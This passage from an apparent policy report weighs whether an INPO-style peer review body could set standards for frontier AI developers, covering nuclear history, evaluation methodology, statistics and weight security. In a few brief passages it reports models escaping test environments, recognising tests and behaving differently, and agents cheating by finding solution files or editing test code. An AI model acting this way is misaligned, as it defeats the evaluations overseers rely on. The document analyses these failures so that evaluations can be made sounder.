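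INPO's findings worked more like advice than like a market-access test. A plant normally kept running while its owner replied, and because ordering a shutdown was the NRC's job, INPO's criteria did not have to be precise enough to justify one. A market-access test leaves less time for argument because every week of dispute delays a product. Someone also has to choose the exact score at which a model fails and defend that choice to a company that may lose a great deal of money because of it.

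Private advice requires reasonable agreement about good practice and a reviewer whose judgement the company respects. A rating that affects premiums also requires different assessors to reach the same result. A condition of release requires all of this, plus evidence that the test separates dangerous models from safe ones and will still do so for the next model. AI practice could be mature enough for private advice years before it is mature enough for a release test.

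A company can ignore a peer reviewer's advice. INPO had the industry's chief executives and an insurer to press companies to follow its advice, and an AI body would need some pressure of its own. A mistaken finding does more harm when companies are under pressure to act on it, so the criteria would have to become firmer as the consequences became more serious.

### When advice becomes binding

This argument assumes that a criterion written as advice will stay advisory. Critics can reply that the people who write it do not control how others use it. Loose wording that is harmless in a private conversation may do serious harm in a statute, an insurance policy or a government contract.

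Safety frameworks have already moved in this direction, from a voluntary promise to a legal duty in less than two years. According to METR, sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's comparison of the frameworks also covered guidance from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework.

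Insurance and procurement could also turn advice into obligation, a shift that Brundage and colleagues intend. They cite a proposed underwriting standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. They recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and they expect audits to help companies show in court that they took reasonable care. They also describe early norms as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later require.

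Ministers may legislate before technical bodies finish their work. On the day UK AISI said it had no wish to impose requirements, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying "We will legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering how to have serious AI incidents and near-misses identified and reported, possibly through a cybersecurity bill already in progress. That proposal was separate from UK AISI's work on best practice, but a reporting law would need definitions, and legislators would probably look for them first in whatever the technical bodies had written.

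The critics are right that advisory criteria tend to be enforced, and anyone who writes one should expect this. But it is a weaker reason for writing none, because insurers, courts and government buyers need something to judge by. Without criteria from people who know the work, they may rely on published scorecards or the companies' own policies. Writers can limit the damage by stating what use a criterion suits and what evidence supports it, much as INPO labelled its Good Practices as optional.

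The risk of turning a criterion into law also depends on the kind of criterion. Making advice about independent review mandatory may force a company to hold some reviews that achieve little, but a legal threshold based on a provisional biology test score could block a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

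## How settled nuclear practice was when INPO wrote its criteria

Unlike AI developers, the nuclear industry had decades of operating experience when INPO wrote its criteria. But the industry's firmest knowledge was about engineering. It knew much less about how to run a plant safely, and INPO began evaluating plants before it had written half of its criteria.

### Evaluations before criteria

Under a 1979 industry plan, the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, one INPO division would write the criteria as "benchmarks" of excellence, using what evaluators saw at the plants, the event reports that utilities already filed with the NRC, and its own studies. An industry panel would then review the drafts.

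INPO's leaders briefed the NRC's commissioners on their progress on 11 March 1980. INPO's president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral, said that the evaluations would at first help INPO develop the benchmarks, and that INPO would compare plants against them later (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). INPO called its first visits pilot evaluations because it was still "learning and developing" its method. It had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

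In a July letter, INPO (1980) reported three pilot visits between February and April and two official evaluations, in May and June. It had identified 80 areas of plant operations that needed criteria and had written preliminary criteria for 39. Wilkinson's toughest immediate challenge was finding experienced evaluators, not finishing the criteria.

By December 1981 INPO had evaluated 50 operating stations, according to *INPO status and evaluation program*. Its staff had grown to 260, and its budget had risen from $11 million to $32 million.

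### How the criteria changed

Three early INPO reports show how quickly the institute revised its approach: *Evaluation of H. B. Robinson Nuclear Plant* (1981), *Evaluation of Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (1981), and *Evaluation of Salem Generating Station* (1983).

| | Robinson, February–March 1981 | Sequoyah, July 1981 | Salem, October 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators worked from | Preliminary criteria | Written criteria, which INPO sent to the plant in advance | Performance objectives with supporting criteria |
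| What they asked about quality assurance | Does an approved, adequately staffed and independent programme exist? | Is the programme effective? | Does it ensure that people do safety-related work effectively? |
| What they did with problems outside the criteria | Listed them separately, as "Category II" | Listed them separately, as "Category II" | Placed every finding under a broad objective |

When INPO applied its draft criteria to Robinson, the plant had been running for ten years, since 1971. The evaluators used 40 written procedures, one of which had reached its fifth revision. They reserved Category II for practices that the industry generally recognised as desirable but that INPO had not yet put into its criteria. About 15 of the report's roughly 60 findings were in Category II, so they rested on the evaluators' knowledge of good practice.

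The change in quality assurance matters most for AI. At Robinson, INPO stated that its criteria did not yet cover whether the programme worked. Four months later, at Sequoyah, its evaluators were looking at that. An AI body could probably write criteria that don't cover effectiveness just as early, but it would need much longer than four months to learn to judge whether a developer's tests catch dangerous models.

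INPO also recommended improvements before it had finished its guidance on how to make them. In 1981 it advised Salem's owner to extend its quality programmes to equipment outside the safety systems. By the next evaluation, the owner had done some of this and planned to consider further changes after reading the Good Practice that INPO was still developing on the subject.

By then INPO had adopted the hierarchy of objectives and criteria that Polich later saw at Point Beach. The Salem report lists 51 objectives in seven areas. A typical one is that preventive maintenance "should contribute to optimum performance and reliability of plant equipment". INPO was still editing the text that summer. An index from the NRC (2020) lists a 103-page copy marked up with changes as of 17 August 1982. By September INPO had also written criteria for construction projects, which Consumers Power, a Michigan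 utility, proposed to use at its unfinished Midland plant.

INPO issued further editions of its criteria, including INPO 85-001 in 1985 and INPO 05-003 in May 2005 (INPO, 2005), and their scope widened. Early evaluators looked at corporate headquarters only in passing, but later criteria included an objective for independent corporate oversight. The industry's trade association, NEI, cites that objective in *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* (2016).

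INPO does not publish its current criteria. The nearest public equivalent comes from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which runs peer reviews internationally. WANO (2019) announced a revision of its objectives and criteria, and the *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (WANO, 2023) lists the objectives but not the criteria. Safety culture comes first on that list, while the 51 objectives at Salem did not include one for it.

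### What the industry knew in 1979

US utilities had run power reactors since 1957 and accumulated several hundred reactor-years of operating experience. Most of the plants worked on the same physical principles, and an evaluator who returned to the Robinson plant would find the same reactor. AI developers have extensive evidence about how people use their models, but they often replace those models, and a new one can behave differently from the last.

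The US Navy had been running reactors since the mid-1950s. Wilkinson had been the first captain of the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and had helped train its crew and establish its operating procedures. The people who advised on INPO's design included a former head of a naval nuclear power school and a former director of safety at NASA. An AI body could recruit from aviation, nuclear power and computer security, but those recruits would not have run frontier models. Most people who have run them work for the companies under review.

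The industry also had engineering codes, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' rules for pressure vessels, and technical limits from equipment suppliers. INPO's evaluators relied on such limits at Salem when they found that the plant's laboratory could not accurately measure iron, copper and chloride at the levels that the supplier or the plant's own procedures specified. INPO did not have to work out safe water chemistry itself. AI has standards for management and security, but no supplier or engineering society can give a reviewer comparable limits for a model's behaviour.

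Federal rules for reactor operators were almost as old as the industry. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began writing them after Congress passed the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had argued that plant owners should be responsible for training instead. By 1979 federal rules also covered plant design and quality assurance. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice give AI developers some duties, but neither is as technically detailed as the nuclear rules, and training a frontier model doesn't require an operator's licence.

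Engineers also had a list of ways a reactor core could be damaged. The federal *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 traced the sequences of failures that could melt a core and estimated their probabilities. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, who later joined INPO's advisory council, found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The list was therefore useful to the industry, but the probabilities were not reliable. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, came into wider use only in the 1980s, according to NEI's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*.

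Engineers could draw up such a list by working backwards from the fuel overheating, a physical step that the worst reactor accidents share. AI safety frameworks cover several dangers that have no physical step in common, such as help with biological weapons and models that escape human control. The frameworks also deal only with dangers that somebody has already imagined, as Collman and colleagues objected.

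This gap affects process criteria as well as outcome criteria. At Robinson, INPO looked for a rule that a second person must check certain safety-related hand valves, because the control room had no indicator for them. People in any careful industry might think of a second check, but identifying the valves took reactor engineering. A reviewer of AI safety practice can ask whether a second person checks an agent's permissions before a dangerous test, but has no equally complete list of the settings that matter.

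Despite all this knowledge, the plants were not well run. William Lee, INPO's chairman, told the commissioners in March 1980 that the industry had equated safety with complying with regulations and had learned that this was wrong. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the accident as poor. INPO's criteria dealt mainly with management and daily operations, where the industry was weaker. The premise that the criteria came out of settled practice is therefore about half right, because engineers understood the machines well but INPO's criteria for managing them were new.

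### The regulator was experimenting too

The NRC had been trying since early 1976 to compare how well the companies it licensed were performing. The NRC's *Licensee Regulatory Performance Evaluation* (1979) describes three methods that its inspection office had tried:

- A statistical method scored each plant against the others on rule violations, avoidable events, radioactive releases and workers' exposure to radiation.
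- A trend analysis looked for repeated or connected failures and at how management had responded.
- A survey collected the opinions of inspectors and their regional managers.

All three had technical shortcomings. Some staff pointed out that differences between inspectors could hide differences between plants, and that the rules varied from plant to plant. Staff disagreed about how useful the results were. The office's managers still asked for a two-year trial of a combined method. They warned that a plant in the lowest group was not necessarily less safe than the others, and they called performance, like safety, "elusive".

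The trial never took place. Stello (1980), in *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance*, reported that the accident at Three Mile Island had intervened and that the NRC was preparing a replacement. Boards of inspectors and supervisors would reach a consensus on each plant and record any substantive dissent. They would study trends in violations but not analyse the numbers statistically. The first assessments were due to begin in April 1980, although some parts of the method did not yet exist. After a briefing on the first results in September 1981, the NRC's commissioners ordered changes to the manual. They also told their staff to find ways to work with INPO on future techniques, partly so that the NRC could "gain confidence in our own techniques". The NRC was still testing new approaches in 1999, when it tried a revised oversight process at 13 plants for six months (NRC, *Pilot Program*).

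So the regulator could not agree on how to rank plants, even though it had far more operating data than any AI body would have at the start. INPO's evaluators could still tell Robinson's managers what to improve. The reports on Robinson and Salem gave no numerical grade, only a list of strengths and findings and a general judgement that the plant was operating safely. INPO intended its judgements to have greater consequences eventually. Lee told the commissioners that it would one day certify which utilities were eligible for insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident.

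### The reactor startups' objection

The nuclear industry is now debating timing too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors to have joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early for us to fully commit to following INPO's framework". His reasons were that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought and that the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, Aalo would keep using best practices from INPO and others.

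Jeff Place, an executive vice president at INPO, acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said it had helped bring a next-generation reactor into service in China and that newcomers could join an advisory committee and influence how INPO works. He also argued that membership saves money, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO had 11 reactor vendors in the supplier programme, had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early contact with another five. It had not yet spoken to some of the companies in the federal pilot, so not every absent company had refused to join.

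Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, pointed to cost, which Glotfelty did not mention. Morris said that young companies question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, though he was describing the startups in general and not speaking for Aalo. New technology cannot be the whole explanation, because TerraPower and X-energy, whose designs are cooled by sodium and helium instead of water, had both joined the supplier programme.

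The supplier principles also leave plenty of room for new designs. INPO's *Principles for Excellence in Nuclear Supplier Performance* (2014) cover matters such as training, quality assurance and learning from experience, which apply whatever coolant a reactor uses. INPO took most of the principles from those for operating plants, with little or no change, and kept them general because suppliers differ so much. It left open whether more detailed versions would follow.

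Aalo's objection is stronger against detailed criteria. Many of the new companies have only designs on paper, so they have no control room for evaluators to observe, and the federal rules that INPO's criteria would supplement are not ready. A company could reasonably delay a full commitment until those rules are ready, but the wait is a poor reason to stay away from the advisory committee.

Delay also harms more than the startups themselves. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's members helped build that culture, and the argument is much weaker for companies that have never belonged. A government that relied on a voluntary AI body could make the same mistake by relaxing its oversight of the whole industry based on the companies that had joined.

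### How far AI could follow the same path

INPO would have struggled to pass the four maturity tests in 1980. It had little evidence, if any, that its criteria reduced harm. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but it dates from 1998. The criteria were also changing within months. Even agreement on them came partly from the drafting. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the utilities helped develop the criteria and then committed to meet them. If INPO had waited until it could pass all four tests, it would have lost the visits that helped it improve the text.

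INPO's early history is good evidence that a peer-review body can start before practice settles, but it is only one case, and people remember it because INPO lasted. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, so INPO's early criteria were not the only reason plants became safer.

An AI body would learn more slowly because it would have fewer companies to visit. INPO could try its drafts on 50 stations in under two years, and by the end of 1985 it expected to have evaluated most operating plants at least four times, according to *INPO and the industry* (1985). If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI began with its three founders and visited each twice a year, it would need more than eight years to make 50 visits, and the models from the first visits would be long out of date by then.

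The larger difference is in what reviewers can safely conclude. After two weeks on site using preliminary criteria, INPO told Robinson's owner that the plant was operating safely. It could do this because the plant also had an NRC licence, emergency cooling and a containment building, so a problem the evaluators missed would not necessarily have harmed the public. An AI company has fewer independent safeguards, and it cannot recall a stolen model. An AI review body could visit companies while still writing and revising its criteria, as INPO did, but its early reports should only list faults to fix, without declaring a company safe.

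## Whether safety evaluations can be held to a common standard

A team visiting an AI company to list its faults would spend much of its time on safety evaluations, because the company's decisions about safeguards and release depend on them. Testers now agree on much of what a simple automated test needs to be sound. They agree on less about tests of AI agents, and they have no consensus on how much help from a model is too much.

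### How an evaluation runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testing this takes five steps, and the testers' choices at each step can change the result.

1. The developer and outside experts describe how the harm could come about, which they call a threat model. They have to decide who the attacker is. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year or so of testing, suggests using real beginners' prompts if the attacker would be a beginner. An expert's prompts might draw out better answers than a beginner could get.
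2. They choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, since testing it directly could itself be dangerous. Coverage matters here. UK AISI found that performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not clear a model in the others.
3. For capability elicitation, the testers choose the prompts and tools, how long the model may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. A model that refuses a question may still know the answer.
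4. They score the results. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a second AI model often marks the open-ended ones, using a rubric that experts wrote. The testers also decide how many attempts the model gets. If it solves a task once in every five attempts on average, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.
5. The developer compares the result with its capability threshold and decides which safeguards the model needs.

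The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to carry out the last step. The least demanding is to check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model the developer already considered safe enough. A developer that cannot show this can test for a "bottleneck", a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence stops most would-be attackers. The most demanding way is to simulate much of the attack by asking novices to carry out a safe version of it with and without the model.

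The comparison with an older model depends on the earlier judgement having been right, and the bottleneck test depends on the experts having picked the right skill. UK AISI uses quick automated tests to decide where to look harder, and considers it an open question how far their results can stand in for those of slower tests.

### Four qualities of a good evaluation

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed four qualities that standards for these evaluations should protect:

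- Internal validity: the result is true of the model in the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test.
- Reproducibility: someone who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.
- Portability: different organisations can run the evaluation on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

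When they wrote, no standards for such evaluations existed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice now requires developers to show the first three qualities. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the network of government testing bodies that met in San Diego in December 2025. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

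Portability is the strongest of the four. Free software such as UK AISI's Inspect includes many public tests and works with models from different companies. Secrecy is now a bigger obstacle than engineering. Testers cannot freely share dangerous biology questions, and sharing any test more widely makes it more likely to leak into training data. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold such sensitive material, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

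A second team has little chance of repeating an evaluation's result without detailed records of how it was run. Two cloud providers can offer models with the same name but materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed its copy to save money. A model's answers also vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the code and every relevant setting.

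Testers know many of the common faults that undermine internal validity and have remedies for them. Models sometimes earn points without doing the task, by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Testers can cut off internet access and read the transcripts. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Practice still varies among evaluators, but a reviewer could check whether a company uses each remedy.

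External validity is the weakest of the four, because better laboratory practices alone cannot ensure it. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. Anyone could download the model and cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the result was weak evidence of what a determined user could do with it.

### One model, two scores

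ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, and developers do not use it to decide whether a model is dangerous. It puts a model in simple two-dimensional games without explaining the rules and measures how efficiently the model learns to win, compared with people. It is useful here because its organiser, the ARC Prize foundation, has published scores for the same model in two different setups.

The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and is the same for every developer's model. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

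| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The third gives ARC Prize's November figures, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored below 1%.

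The score depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed as well as on the harness. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning level, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. A standard that fixed only the harness or only the amount of reasoning would still let two assessors report very different scores.

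Both setups are legitimate. ARC Prize, which now reports both, argues that the plain one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. NAAIMES similarly wants evaluators to mark every model's answers the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

The higher score matters more for a dangerous ability, because an attacker has no reason to use the plain setup. If a developer had set its threshold at 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it in only one of the two setups.

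The episode also shows how much the search for testing errors depends on the tester's motives. OpenAI was puzzled by its models' low scores, went through the game records and found that the official harness was discarding the models' reasoning after every move. A developer wants a high score on a puzzle-solving test, so it has good reason to investigate a low one. It has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of bioweapons skill, because that score makes release easier. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of how hard the company looked for mistakes in the tests its model "passed".

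### What fifty tasks can show

Two assessors who use the same setup can still disagree by chance. Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, a score of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.069, and 1.96 times this is about 0.136. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 46% to 74%. If the threshold is 50%, assessors cannot tell from this result whether the model's true pass rate is above or below it.

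Suppose the model would pass 55% of all possible tasks of this kind, and two assessors each draw 50 of them at random. Each assessor has about a one-in-five chance of getting a score below 50%. Their scores would fall on opposite sides of the threshold in nearly a third of cases, even though neither assessor had made a mistake.

Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 370 tasks. Good tasks in specialised fields are expensive to write, and careful elicitation uses many of them up. NAAIMES recommends tuning the prompts on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another that the testers have not looked at. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score, which is only 10 to 15 tasks in a 50-task test. Nine passes out of 15 is also 60%, but the interval runs from about 35% to 85%. NAAIMES accepts that these percentages for dividing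 the tasks are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

A company can handle this uncertainty honestly by deciding in advance what to do when the interval includes the threshold. A cautious rule would treat the model as dangerous unless the whole interval lay below 50%. On a 50-task test, this would allow at most 18 passes. A lenient rule would consider only the score and allow up to 24. Choosing between these rules requires the company to make a judgement about risk that statistics cannot settle.

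NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a more refined method, which NIST tried on 22 models and three public tests. The method accounts for how hard each question is and often measures the uncertainty more precisely, but it cannot help if the questions don't represent the danger well.

### From the screen to the laboratory

By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on some written tests of biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether this ability helped beginners do real laboratory work. Their trial closely resembles the attack simulation that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and the Forum was one of the trial's two funders.

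The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

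Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap this small. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial could not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the most likely effect was about 1.4 times the usual success rate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

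The trial shows that a written test can be a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. Participants found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to check. Beginners may also miss a wrong answer that an expert would catch. A developer relying only on written tests might therefore overestimate the danger from beginners, though the same tests could underestimate what a skilled person could do with the model.

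Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users keep improving. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. A study on this scale could not fit into the 30 days of pre-release testing that Hassabis proposes. A standards body could use such trials to check whether its quick tests predict anything useful, but could not demand a new trial for each release.

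Even so, reviewers could check how the researchers ran the trial. After it ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied made the first target unrealistic. They reported the change and made it before learning who was in which group; making it after seeing the results would have been a serious fault.

A model can also weaken external validity by recognising a test. If the prompt seems artificial, the model may behave differently than it would with a real user, so good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of good conduct later. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any case where a model mentions that it might be in a test. But a model can notice without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure how often that happens.

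### What the testers have agreed on

In early 2026, NIST put out a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers choosing and running automated tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging. NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July.

The NAAIMES document, written mainly for outside evaluators, covers elicitation in more detail. Besides the separate sets of tasks, it recommends stating precisely what the test measures, running each task several times, and recording every setting that the testers tried and rejected. It also recommends that people check a sample of any marking done by an AI model. Testing bodies from ten governments put their names to the document, which is good evidence of agreement on how to run such tests.

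The agreement is narrow, however. NAAIMES left out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have no guidance on whether a score of 60% is alarming. It also excluded trials like that of Hong and colleagues, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

The Frontier Model Forum's report comes closer to that question because it explains how developers connect a test result to a threat and a threshold. It also recommends some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it, and clear responsibility for acting on the results. But it describes the practice of the Forum's own members and leaves out testing by outsiders. It also accepts that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously links the evidence to the conclusion. That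 is sensible advice while the field is still changing, but it gives a reviewer few specific requirements to check a company against.

Terminology is less of a problem than it was. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates tests of a model's maximum capability, which developers run before adding safeguards, from tests of the safeguards themselves. A reviewer needs to know which kind of test produced a score. A low score on a capability test is reassuring even if someone steals the model, but on a safeguard test it may mean only that the safeguards held.

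NIST's latest work, a draft from August 2026, offers organisations a method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This approach suits a hospital that wants to check a chatbot before buying it, but a peer reviewer comparing three developers would find it harder to use tests that each developer had built for itself.

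### The gap for agents

The largest omission is tests of AI agents. OpenAI's models were working as agents when they broke out of their test environment, as were the models in UK AISI's own testing incident. NAAIMES says many of its practices also apply to agents, but it excludes tests of agents from its scope and refers evaluators to NIST's draft and to work by METR and others. UK AISI says NAAIMES plans further guidance with particular attention to agents.

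Agents are harder to test because testers must also choose which tools the agent has, how the surrounding software guides it, and how securely to isolate it from other computers. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much one such choice can matter, even in a small closed game. Agents also have more opportunities to cheat, since they can search for files and change the test's code.

Agents can also be unreliable, completing a task on one attempt and failing the identical task on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to cover this. Whether unreliability is reassuring depends on the threat. An agent that breaks into a computer system once in 20 attempts would be too unreliable for most jobs, but an attacker who can run it 20 times for a few dollars may need only one success.

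Singapore's AI safety institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, an area where the network found no settled practice in December 2025. The advice covers how to build realistic test environments and how to judge both a system's result and the way it reached that result. The network has not yet adopted the advice as common practice.

### Two draft criteria

Judged by the maturity tests, the procedure for running an automated test is ready for a written criterion. An INPO-style version might read:

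> Before running a test that will inform a release decision, the developer records which threat the test concerns, which setups it will use, and what the developer will do if the result's range of uncertainty includes the threshold. The developer keeps the tasks for the final score separate from those used for tuning, and keeps full logs, including settings it tried and rejected.

Practitioners broadly agree on these steps, although the advance decision about uncertainty goes further than the NAAIMES text. Different reviewers should usually reach the same finding, because they can compare file dates and check whether the sets of tasks overlap. Nobody has tested this with two separate teams, however. The evidence that the criterion reduces harm is indirect. OpenAI's discovery about the harness shows that checking a setup can reveal ability that a test had missed, but the discovery was made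 in a game. The criterion should also last until the next review, because it does not depend on any particular test or score.

Reviewers could adapt INPO's "challenge", which showed whether a plant's staff already knew about its defects. They could read a sample of an AI company's transcripts, pick out the strange ones, and ask whether the testers had noticed them and what they did next. If the company kept perfect records but could not answer these questions, it would have a problem that checking its documents would not reveal.

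The second draft is not ready:

> The model scores below 50% on a standard set of biology tasks, so it would not give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

Developers and researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help from a model. Two assessors could reach opposite results because they used different harnesses, or by chance even if they used the same one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, strong scores on written tests did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory, which is a reason to doubt conclusions about practical help drawn from such scores. The set of tasks might also soon become too easy, given how quickly models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to completing it.

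To make the second criterion feasible, a standards body would have to standardize the setup, write enough tasks to keep the uncertainty small, and show that separate teams get similar results. It would also need several laboratory trials, with models of different strengths, to show that people get further when helped by higher-scoring models. In the meantime, a reviewer could still ask for the score and how the company obtained it, and could report when a test was too weak to support the company's conclusion.

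## Whether security practice can be held to a common standard

Written criteria look easier to set for security than for safety evaluations. Companies were protecting valuable data long before anyone trained a frontier model, and many auditors already specialise in checking how they do it. That history supports Meserole's view that AI companies can rely largely on established methods. He is probably right where the attackers are criminals, but those methods offer less assurance against intelligence services, or against a model that attacks other people's computers during a test.

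### What needs protecting

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, so theft is a concern only for models whose weights are kept private.

Training methods are harder to guard because they don't sit in one file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes know-how spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy could pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND lists 44 ways of obtaining it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

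Developers also run models internally before release, sometimes with looser restrictions than the public versions have. An intruder can misuse such a model without copying it. The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began.

Test environments need protection in the other direction, because the developer has to keep the model from getting out.

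### What the ordinary certificates show

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks to them, chooses controls and keeps checking that they work. An outside auditor examines this system and normally returns every year. SOC 2, which comes from the American accounting profession, is a report by an accounting firm on whether a company's controls meet published criteria. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

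OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the company's checks. Anthropic reports having both, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long had them for their cloud services. OpenAI's framework also lists red teaming, in which experts attack a system with the owner's permission.

Neither scheme specifies how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop. The company also has a large say in what the audit covers, so a certificate for a customer database is little evidence that the computers holding the weights are secure. Two developers could hold the same certificates even if only one of them prevents an engineer acting alone from copying a model. A visiting team could still use the certificates to save time, by reading what each audit covered and concentrating on what it left out.

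### RAND's five levels

In an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker the system should withstand |
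|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

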